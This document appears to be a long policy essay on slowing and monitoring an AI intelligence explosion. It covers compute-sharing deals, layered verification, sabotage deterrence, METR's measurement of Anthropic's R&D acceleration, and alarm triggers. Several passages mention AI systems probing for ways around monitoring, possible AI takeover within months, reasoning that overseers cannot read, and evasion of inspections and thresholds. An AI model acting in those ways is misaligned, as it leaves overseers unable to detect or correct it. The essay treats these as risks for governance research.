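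A country could also use the missing 1.5% of chips in secret. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would be about 26 times slower than one with all of them. If the project with all the chips took 6.7 months to go from 10 to 1,000, the secret one would take almost 15 years. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade.

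Fifteen years could be too optimistic, because a secret project could read the published algorithms. A commenter on the post also worries that such a project would have chips equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, which the commenter estimates is enough computing power to run at least 1.5 million human brains. The reply is that algorithms, unlike chips, would leak anyway, so the plan gets most of its progress from adding chips and restricts the use of new algorithms. If the world's stock of chips grew 100-fold, the secret project's share would fall from 1.5% to 0.015%.

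The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of being adopted by governments. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it were adopted, but he considers every alternative worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the alternatives in the scenario, which include sabotaging China's efforts in order to gain time, using the American lead to work on safety, racing to superintelligence, and shutting development down completely. The authors have some sympathy for a shutdown but expect it to be unstable and hard to agree on.

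Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that supports a shutdown, doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to reach wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop. People who don't expect superintelligence soon also object to the plan. Mowshowitz grants that they should, since it would impose large burdens to prevent something they think won't happen.

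### What inspectors would have to verify

Each side will want proof that the other is complying, since a country that slowed down alone could lose its position. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is a good thing to inspect because it can be measured and only a few companies have large amounts of it. According to the brief, inspectors could check, now or soon, the amount of compute, its location and how it is divided between training and running models, among other things.

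Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- models and their outputs came from the training and computation that the developer declared;
- those models, data and code meet the agreed rules;
- the declared work accounts for all the chips in known data centres;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many sites.

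Inspectors need to both find data centres and monitor what the chips inside are doing, because a cheat will exploit whichever task they do worse. Even perfect records from every known data centre are of little use if a country can build another one in secret. For a software intelligence explosion, however, not knowing what the chips are doing is the bigger problem, because a company needs no new chips to start one.

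Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could cover all four tasks, and the others would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
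| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help to estimate total computation, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | Some of the technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | A small and loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

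Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat all the declared work. If 1% of it is false, repeating 300 randomly chosen pieces gives a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. The developer could still try to invent records that pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such records as an unsolved research problem.

Several weak layers of detection can be strong in combination. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, they may not be independent, because a government might defeat several at once by running a secret project at a remote site with a few loyal people.

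The last three layers need little new technology, so governments could start with them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the other layers until they have had substantial research, testing and investment. According to Astral Codex Ten, monitoring equipment for Plan A will probably take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which leaves little time to spare.

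Verification also has two particular weaknesses in a fast transition. The first is that Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. In the reference case, the last tenfold gain inside the window takes less than two months, so inspectors would need almost continuous records. The second is that automated AI research involves running models as well as training them. If inspectors confirmed only that a data centre had stopped training, the company could still run models there to search for better algorithms, so inspectors would also need to know what the models were working on.

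### If the deal collapses

Plan A could make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal failed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The plan restrains software from about 2030, but the world keeps making chips. Their total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

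Davidson uses an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. Going from 10 to 1,000 takes 6.7 months in the reference case, but would take about eight days in 2033 and eight hours in 2040.

Those times are too short to take literally. One commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some work has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, extra chips don't make the result arrive sooner, and they don't shorten any minimum time needed to produce each generation of models. However, a company with 100 times the computing power could make its first new model much larger, so even a few slow generations could greatly increase its models' capabilities.

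The overhang would include algorithms as well as chips. Companies would have published algorithms that the two governments considered too dangerous to use, and a defector could start using them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try using them. A government that feared somebody else was about to break the deal would have a reason to break it first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. Davidson gives two extremes. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly increase the danger. But if the risk of extinction is only 10% and compute limits would otherwise prevent a software explosion, the extra chips could cause one.

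A simple calculation shows how much the answer can change. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds. Let p be the risk without any deal, q the risk if a deal collapses, and s the chance that it collapses. The deal reduces the overall risk if:

(1 − s) · 5% + s · q < p

| Risk without a deal (p) | Risk after a collapse (q) | The deal reduces risk if the chance of collapse is below |
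|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 11% |

These values are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree that the deal is fragile can still disagree about whether to sign it. Someone in the first row should accept almost any deal, while someone in the last row should accept only a very reliable one.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. The main drawback is the risk to safety, because developers with fewer chips may need smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, rather than very large models that reason in readable text. Better software is also easier to steal than chips. He is unsure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with software because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy them.

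The AI Futures Project had anticipated the problem. One of the plan's four principles is that progress should be reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, the world would return to roughly where it was before. In the follow-up post, it also discusses Davidson's alternative and says that limiting compute instead of algorithms would make the plan easier to enforce. This is a significant concession, because it leaves reversibility as the main defence of the original version.

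### Deterrence by sabotage

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to make progress reversible. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy that country's data centres.

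Davidson doubts this would work, for three reasons. The victim would have to notice the violation almost immediately. A delay of several days could be too long, and millions of expert-level AI systems might be looking for ways around the monitoring. The victim would then have to destroy the data centres before the defector could defend them or copy its best models elsewhere. Davidson worries most that the victim would be unwilling to destroy them.

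Nuclear deterrence is a misleading comparison for Plan A, because it relies on fear of retaliation to stop each side from attacking, while Plan A needs each side to be ready to attack even though retaliation would destroy its own data centres. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. China would have an additional reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would leave it with about a tenth of America's computing power instead of about half. Each country would keep some chips in storage that the other couldn't reach, and the United States would have far more of them.

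Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb data centres, without human approval. That might remove human hesitation, but it would make a false alarm much more dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that exposed data centres could tempt a country to seize or destroy them first, or to act quickly on a mistaken warning. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than countries with their own politics. Mowshowitz thinks both countries might well agree if the plan paid them enough.

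Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could deter a race even without a treaty. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that tried to reach superintelligence first would expect rivals to disable its project by hacking it or, in extreme cases, attacking its data centres. Supporters think this arrangement could be stable if states explained in advance how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happened inside them.

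This kind of deterrence needs much less agreement than Plan A, and would operate before the world had built up 100 times as many chips. But it also depends on detecting a rival's progress in time. In the reference case, a country that discovered a rival's project at an A of 100 would have less than two months to confirm it, issue a warning and act. Because a threat of sabotage doesn't set a pace for development, each country would have to guess how fast it could go before somebody attacked, and companies on the same side could keep racing one another.

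### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

The agreements of 2026 were much weaker than any of these plans. In September, Amodei's first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026).

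Embedded evaluators could help with verification because they can talk to staff and look at systems the public never sees. METR and Redwood have already found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed. But a promise of access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a training run, and a company that made the promise voluntarily can withdraw it.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Common auditing could make companies easier to compare, but it would not address the lead problem unless the companies also agreed on how long to wait or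 how much compute to use.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow its development. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An incident channel could prevent a false alarm from turning into an attack, which would make deterrence safer, but it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's data centres.

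At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a legally required wait, and Altman and Brockman were proposing shared standards. The leading American companies therefore wanted binding rules but didn't yet have them. A domestic law could solve the lead problem among those companies. It could solve the problem with China only to the extent that Kokotajlo is right about where China's progress comes from.

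### Who gains from coordination

Rules written with the help of the leading companies may protect them from competition, mainly through licensing. Under Plan A, factories could sell AI chips only to approved customers, so whoever granted the approvals would decide which companies could compete. The cost of inspection is likely to be a smaller barrier, if it really adds no more than 1% to the price of a data centre.

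Kokotajlo shares the fear that a few companies or one president could control "giant armies of supergeniuses". He argues that Plan A would make this less likely because companies would have to publish their research and couldn't race ahead, so others would catch up. Publication would also let people check what values a company had given its systems, though conversations with customers would stay private.

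A government could also use the system to its own advantage, for example by strictly inspecting every company except one it favoured. Chan and colleagues worry that people with secret access to the best AI systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers, and that automating the work of the state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if politicians come to believe superintelligence is near, they will probably take over the companies instead of regulating them.

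To guard against misuse of the inspections, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ignore small computing clusters, use methods that don't reveal trade secrets or personal data, and require several parties to approve any step that disables chips. These safeguards wouldn't help much if the government controlled the inspectors and the courts.

Plan A would also change the balance of power between countries. China has fewer chips than the United States and is behind on algorithms, and the plan would largely close both gaps. That gives China a reason to sign, but it would also put China in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory in the race that followed could produce a single global dictator, though he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

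The amount of research that companies must publish affects all of these risks. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full publication with publishing edited versions, keeping algorithms under tight security, and banning research that needs a lot of compute. Full publication allows the best-informed public debate about safety but means algorithms can't be kept secret. Tight security might prevent theft, but the public would have to trust the people with access. A ban needs only declarations of compute and physical inspections, because there would be no new algorithms to protect or explain. But it would also rule out new training runs.

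## Detecting that an explosion has begun

Any intervention that takes effect only when AI progress speeds up needs a trigger, meaning a quantity to monitor and a value at which the intervention starts. Choosing a trigger is difficult because an intelligence explosion has no obvious first day and AI companies hold most of the evidence. The most detailed attempt to measure acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data.

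*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics that companies could track. Some concern how much of the research AI does, such as AI's scores on tests of research skill, how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, and how the company divides its compute and budget. Others concern oversight, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors escape human review, and what it is allowed to do.

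Each metric can mislead by itself. For example, the share of research spending that goes to chips instead of salaries should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it also rises if a company buys more chips for experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. Using AI for more high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if people were also finding more faults in its work.

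### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. The index sorts the work by level of automation, and its best-known figure is the share that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure could be wrong if they misjudged how much of the work Claude did.

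The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. It could be smaller if Claude does many tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

The share also depends on what counts as work. AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, three months before the index reached 26%. A trigger set at 50% of approved code would already have been met while the index was still far below 50%.

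The index is more informative as a trend. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on only a few months of data, and the last tasks could be the hardest to automate.

OpenAI has mostly published figures on how much it uses AI. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, including to train, evaluate and secure future models. OpenAI has also reported the 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that goes to AI coding. Neither measures how much faster OpenAI's research has become. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong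 progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### The speed-up due to AI

To measure how much AI speeds up research, evaluators have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without it. Companies have mostly asked their staff to estimate the speedup. In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

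Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company's gain could be much smaller. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and didn't help with the rest, research would be only twice as fast.

Earlier surveys had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) criticised one for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed out that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of just 18 Anthropic researchers, one of whom thought that Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for companies to publish the exact question and how long people took to answer it, and for company leaders to give their own estimates of a precisely defined speed-up.

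Counting code is more objective but also hard to interpret. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considers possible explanations for an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, so that researchers then spent most of their time on other tasks that slow them down. Or coding might have sped up much less, but the extra code was valuable enough that people chose to write a lot of it. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

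A randomised trial could give better evidence than a survey, for example by letting researchers use AI on some tasks and not on others. But trials take much more effort, and they may become impractical once researchers can hardly work without AI.

### Software efficiency, generation time and capability

Software efficiency would be the most direct trigger for the reference case, because it is the quantity A in the equation. A company can estimate it by recording how much compute it needs to reach a fixed test score. By one such measure, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But progress towards this old target may differ from progress on the best current models. How fast efficiency is growing inside the companies is one of the figures that Cunningham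 and colleagues most want them to share.

Generation time is easy to record, but it is hard to define what counts as a generation. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Those dates are only a month or two apart, but they don't establish the generation time, because training runs can overlap and a generation in Ord's sense is complete only when a model has helped to build its successor. A company could instead record the time between a model starting to do research and a successor that it helped to build doing the same. If that interval kept shrinking, it would be a warning even if each model were only slightly better than the last.

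Evaluators can use a general capability index without knowing how a company does its research. But such an index also rises with bigger training runs, so evaluators have to separate those gains from gains in software. The result can also depend on which models they include. Epoch AI checks for acceleration using four versions of its data. One includes only models that beat every earlier release, and another includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither includes models that companies keep for themselves, which could be the first to show an explosion.

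### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

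The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate changes substantially with the method.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
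| METR's estimates with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR's estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5× |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

METR's main estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure is lower because either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

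METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace 1.8-fold. That would set off a trigger that required the total pace to double, but not one that required AI alone to double it.

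These estimates may be too high. AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

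METR and Anthropic disagreed more about how to describe the evidence than about the evidence itself. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

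The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

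Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

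People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what will happen next. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself thinks it is less likely than not that an AI system will be able to take over AI research in 2027.

### What measurements can't settle

Better data would reduce this disagreement but could not end it. Ord's mathematical conditions for an explosion depend on what happens as A grows without limit. If f(A) is the rate at which A rises when it has reached a given level, the time until A becomes infinite is:

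t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth has a vertical asymptote only if this total is finite. Measurements cover a limited range of A, but whether the total is finite depends on what happens beyond that range.

Measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion in this mathematical sense. Suppose evaluators measure the reference case perfectly until A reaches 10, when the pace is 2.5 times its starting value. If the equation continues to hold, A reaches infinity eight months later. If the pace instead stays at that level, growth becomes exponential and A remains finite. The measurements are identical in both cases. Progress could also be steady until A reached 10 and only then start to accelerate.

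It is better to base a trigger on the pace that AI progress has already reached than to wait for proof that it will keep accelerating, because a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if it later levelled off. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

Even the current pace is hard to measure early on. After six months of the reference case, A is 2.4. It would be 2.1 if the pace had stayed constant, so measurements that could be off by 20% couldn't reliably distinguish the two. After ten months, A is 5.7 instead of 3.5, which is much easier to detect, but by then the pace has doubled.

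### Setting a trigger

In the reference case, the pace doubles after 10 months and reaches ten times its starting value after 18. If evaluators take three months to confirm the doubling, an intervention can begin in month 13, five months before the pace reaches ten times its starting value. By month 13, A has reached about 14, so AI has been in the critical window for a month.

| Trigger | When the pace reaches it | Time left before the tenfold pace, after three months to confirm | A when confirmed |
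|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.7 months | 8.3 months | 5 |
| 2× | 10 months | 5 months | 14 |
| 3× | 13.3 months | 1.7 months | 70 |
| 4× | 15 months | None | 316 |

A tripling of the pace would be more convincing evidence. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that it might mean AI was having transformative effects on research productivity. But if regulators waited for a tripling and then took three months to confirm it, they would have less than two months to act.

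Three months is a realistic time for confirmation, since METR published its report 12 weeks after starting work at Anthropic. But METR averaged progress over about a year, and an average lags behind the current pace when progress is accelerating. In the reference case, average growth over the previous 12 months doesn't double until month 14.8. Three more months for confirmation would leave about five days before the tenfold pace. A six-month average would leave a little over two months, but would be more sensitive to one unusually good or bad model.

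Regulators could save time by having evaluators inside the company and agreeing on the baseline before the trigger is close. They would also need to choose the method in advance. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company that chose its method afterwards could probably find one that kept its estimate below the threshold.

The reference case starts only when AI does all the research, so its doubling in month 10 is different from the doubling that METR found. Once AI does all the research, the formula implies that going from twice the old pace to ten times takes eight months, whatever the level of A. If Anthropic fully automated its research while working at twice its old pace, it could therefore reach ten times that old pace only eight months later. Until its research is fully automated, the tasks that people still do may slow it down.

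### False alarms and late alarms

A false alarm would delay useful research and might make people ignore the next one, while a late alarm could waste most of the critical window. If F is the cost of a false alarm, L the cost of missing a real explosion, and p the probability that one has begun, acting is better when:

p > F / (F + L)

If missing an explosion is ten times as bad as a false alarm, regulators should act once the probability that an explosion has begun is above 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, they should wait until it is above 50%. Regulators should require stronger evidence for interventions that are more expensive and harder to reverse.

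A rule therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required either the main estimate or the whole interval to be above 2 would not have been triggered, but a rule that required the company to show that its pace had not doubled would have been. The latter rule seems best to me during the critical window, because a company whose pace had exactly doubled would get a main estimate below 2 about half the time.

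Using several indicators can reduce either false alarms or missed accelerations, but usually increases the other. Suppose two independent indicators each detect 80% of real accelerations and give a false alarm 10% of the time. Acting only when both go off cuts false alarms to 1% but detects only 64% of real accelerations. Acting when either goes off detects 96%, with false alarms 19% of the time. A sensible compromise is to start closer monitoring when either goes off, and to impose more burdensome restrictions only when both do or when one gives a very strong reading.

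Once a threshold has consequences, companies also have a reason to stay just below it. They could delay testing their best models or leave them out of the index. Anthropic's estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models, so leaving out a few models could keep the estimate below a trigger set at 1.8. Evaluators would have to compare the list of models with records of every large training run.

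### Who should hold the data

The public can't do this monitoring alone. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to government and to outside auditors. Current reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify which indicators to report. Auditors would also need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, because this affects estimates of r.

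Some of this information should stay confidential. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures privately and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Independent organisations could estimate researcher numbers and compute use from public sources, which would give outsiders a rough check on what companies report.

Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a good reason to keep the details of its methods from the public, but not from everyone who has to decide whether to intervene. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, but couldn't publish the evidence. A better arrangement for a trigger would let companies redact the public version of the report but not the version regulators receive. The public would still learn the measured pace and whether it had passed the threshold. Mowshowitz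 goes further and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

The data also have to arrive quickly. If a company reports every three months and its pace doubles just after a report, regulators may not find out until month 13 of the reference case. If they then took three months to confirm the result, they would have only two months left before the pace reached tenfold. With monthly reports, they would have at least four months.

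## Testing whether an intervention works

An intervention can be triggered in time and still fail to slow anything down. Nobody has tried any of these interventions on fully automated AI research, so evaluators have to rely on weaker evidence from growth models, forecasts, games, experiments, paid attempts at cheating and the pauses of 2026. Before collecting this evidence, they have to say what the intervention should achieve and what would happen without it.

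### The outcome and the counterfactual

The main outcome is the number of months an intervention adds inside the critical window, which in the reference case is the time software efficiency (A) takes to go from 10 to 1,000. Calero argues that preparation becomes more useful the closer AI gets to the dangerous capability, so an evaluator could give later months more weight. If a month counts three times as much once A has passed 100, halving research chips gives 21 weighted months and a speed limit of 20% a month gives 50. Without the weights, the speed limit gives less than twice as many months as halving research chips.

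The second outcome is how much safety work gets done inside the window, because time helps little if nobody uses it. Evaluators can measure this work in years of the original AI workforce's labour, the same unit used for the rules that reserve AI labour for safety. They should also record what the work achieved, because a company can easily spend a lot of labour on safety and find nothing.

The third outcome is the risk that the intervention adds. For example, a longer passage through the window leaves more time for a model to be stolen. If the chance of theft were 1% a month, lengthening the passage from 12 months to 16 would raise the total chance from 11% to 15%. An intervention that adds risk in this way, or by leaving an overhang, has to reduce other risks by more than it adds.

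Outsiders can easily misjudge the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention, if they never saw the original schedule, as with Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. Before an intervention starts, the company could record a baseline by giving an independent evaluator its training schedule, its planned research compute and its own forecast of software efficiency. It then couldn't claim credit for a delay that was going to happen anyway.

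The right comparison is between the pace after an intervention and the pace forecast for the same level of A without it. A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading because the pace would have kept rising anyway. Suppose a company in the reference case halves its research chips when A is 10. The pace immediately drops by half, but eight months later A has reached 57 and the pace is back to its level before the cut. Comparing those two dates would suggest that the cut had achieved nothing, although every stage of the passage is taking twice as long as it otherwise would.

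### Models

A growth model is the easiest test to run, since anyone can rerun it with different assumptions. The table shows, under different assumptions, how many months each of four measures adds to the time it takes to go from 10 to 1,000 with perfect compliance. The column for reviews assumes three-month generations and a complete stop to capability research during each review.

| Assumption | Passage with no measure | Half the research chips | Half the AI copies | Month-long reviews | Speed limit of 20% a month |
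|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 6.7 months | +6.7 | +6.7 | +4 | +19 |
| More duplicated work (λ = 0.5, β = 0.3) | 15 months | +6 | +6 | +6 | +10 |
| r of 1.07 (λ = 1, β = 0.93) | 27 months | +27 | +27 | +12 | +0.2 |
| Initial pace eight times as fast | 0.8 months | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1 | +24 |
| Six-week jump, then limited by experiments | 26 months | +26 | 0 | +9 | +8 |

The fourth row uses an eightfold speed-up, the middle value in the range of 2 to 32 considered in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The last row starts from the 30-fold ceiling on research speed in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and assumes AI labour is so abundant that only experiments limit how fast research goes.

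The ranking of the measures changes with r, since the speed limit adds the most time in the reference case and the least when r is 1.07. This matters less than it seems to, because when r is 1.07 the passage already takes more than two years, so people need help least in that case. I think it is better to compare measures by the shortest passage each one leaves in any row. With the speed limit, the passage never takes less than 25 months. With half the chips, it can take as little as 1.7 months, because a proportional cut only doubles the original time. With reviews, the shortest passage is just under five months, and most of that comes from the assumption that a generation takes three months.

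In every row, though, halving the chips is at least as good as halving the copies. If a regulator can enforce either limit, the model gives no reason to choose the one on copies.

Models can also help evaluators decide what to measure next. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore start by measuring efficiency progress inside the companies.

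Every row of the table uses some version of the same equation, so an error in it would affect them all. Evaluators should therefore repeat the comparison in models with a different structure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, which split software and hardware research into many tasks and automate them gradually. The evidence for a measure is stronger if it performs well in these models too. But no growth model can show whether a company will obey the rule or whether an auditor will detect violations.

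### Forecasts

Forecasters can consider factors that the equations leave out, such as politics and company behaviour. The closest example is a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 and reported in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). It asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed.

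The survey defined "triple" by asking for the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute rises fourfold if, for example, a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance. No single benchmark covers such a wide range of ability, so "the same performance" meant performance that a hypothetical panel of experts would judge to have the same economic value.

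Both groups then answered again on the assumption that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups. Learning that AI systems had beaten people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, would hardly have changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

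The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about what faster AI progress would lead to. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking them to assume a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Two such groups could therefore agree on how much an intervention slows AI progress and still disagree about whether it's worth having.

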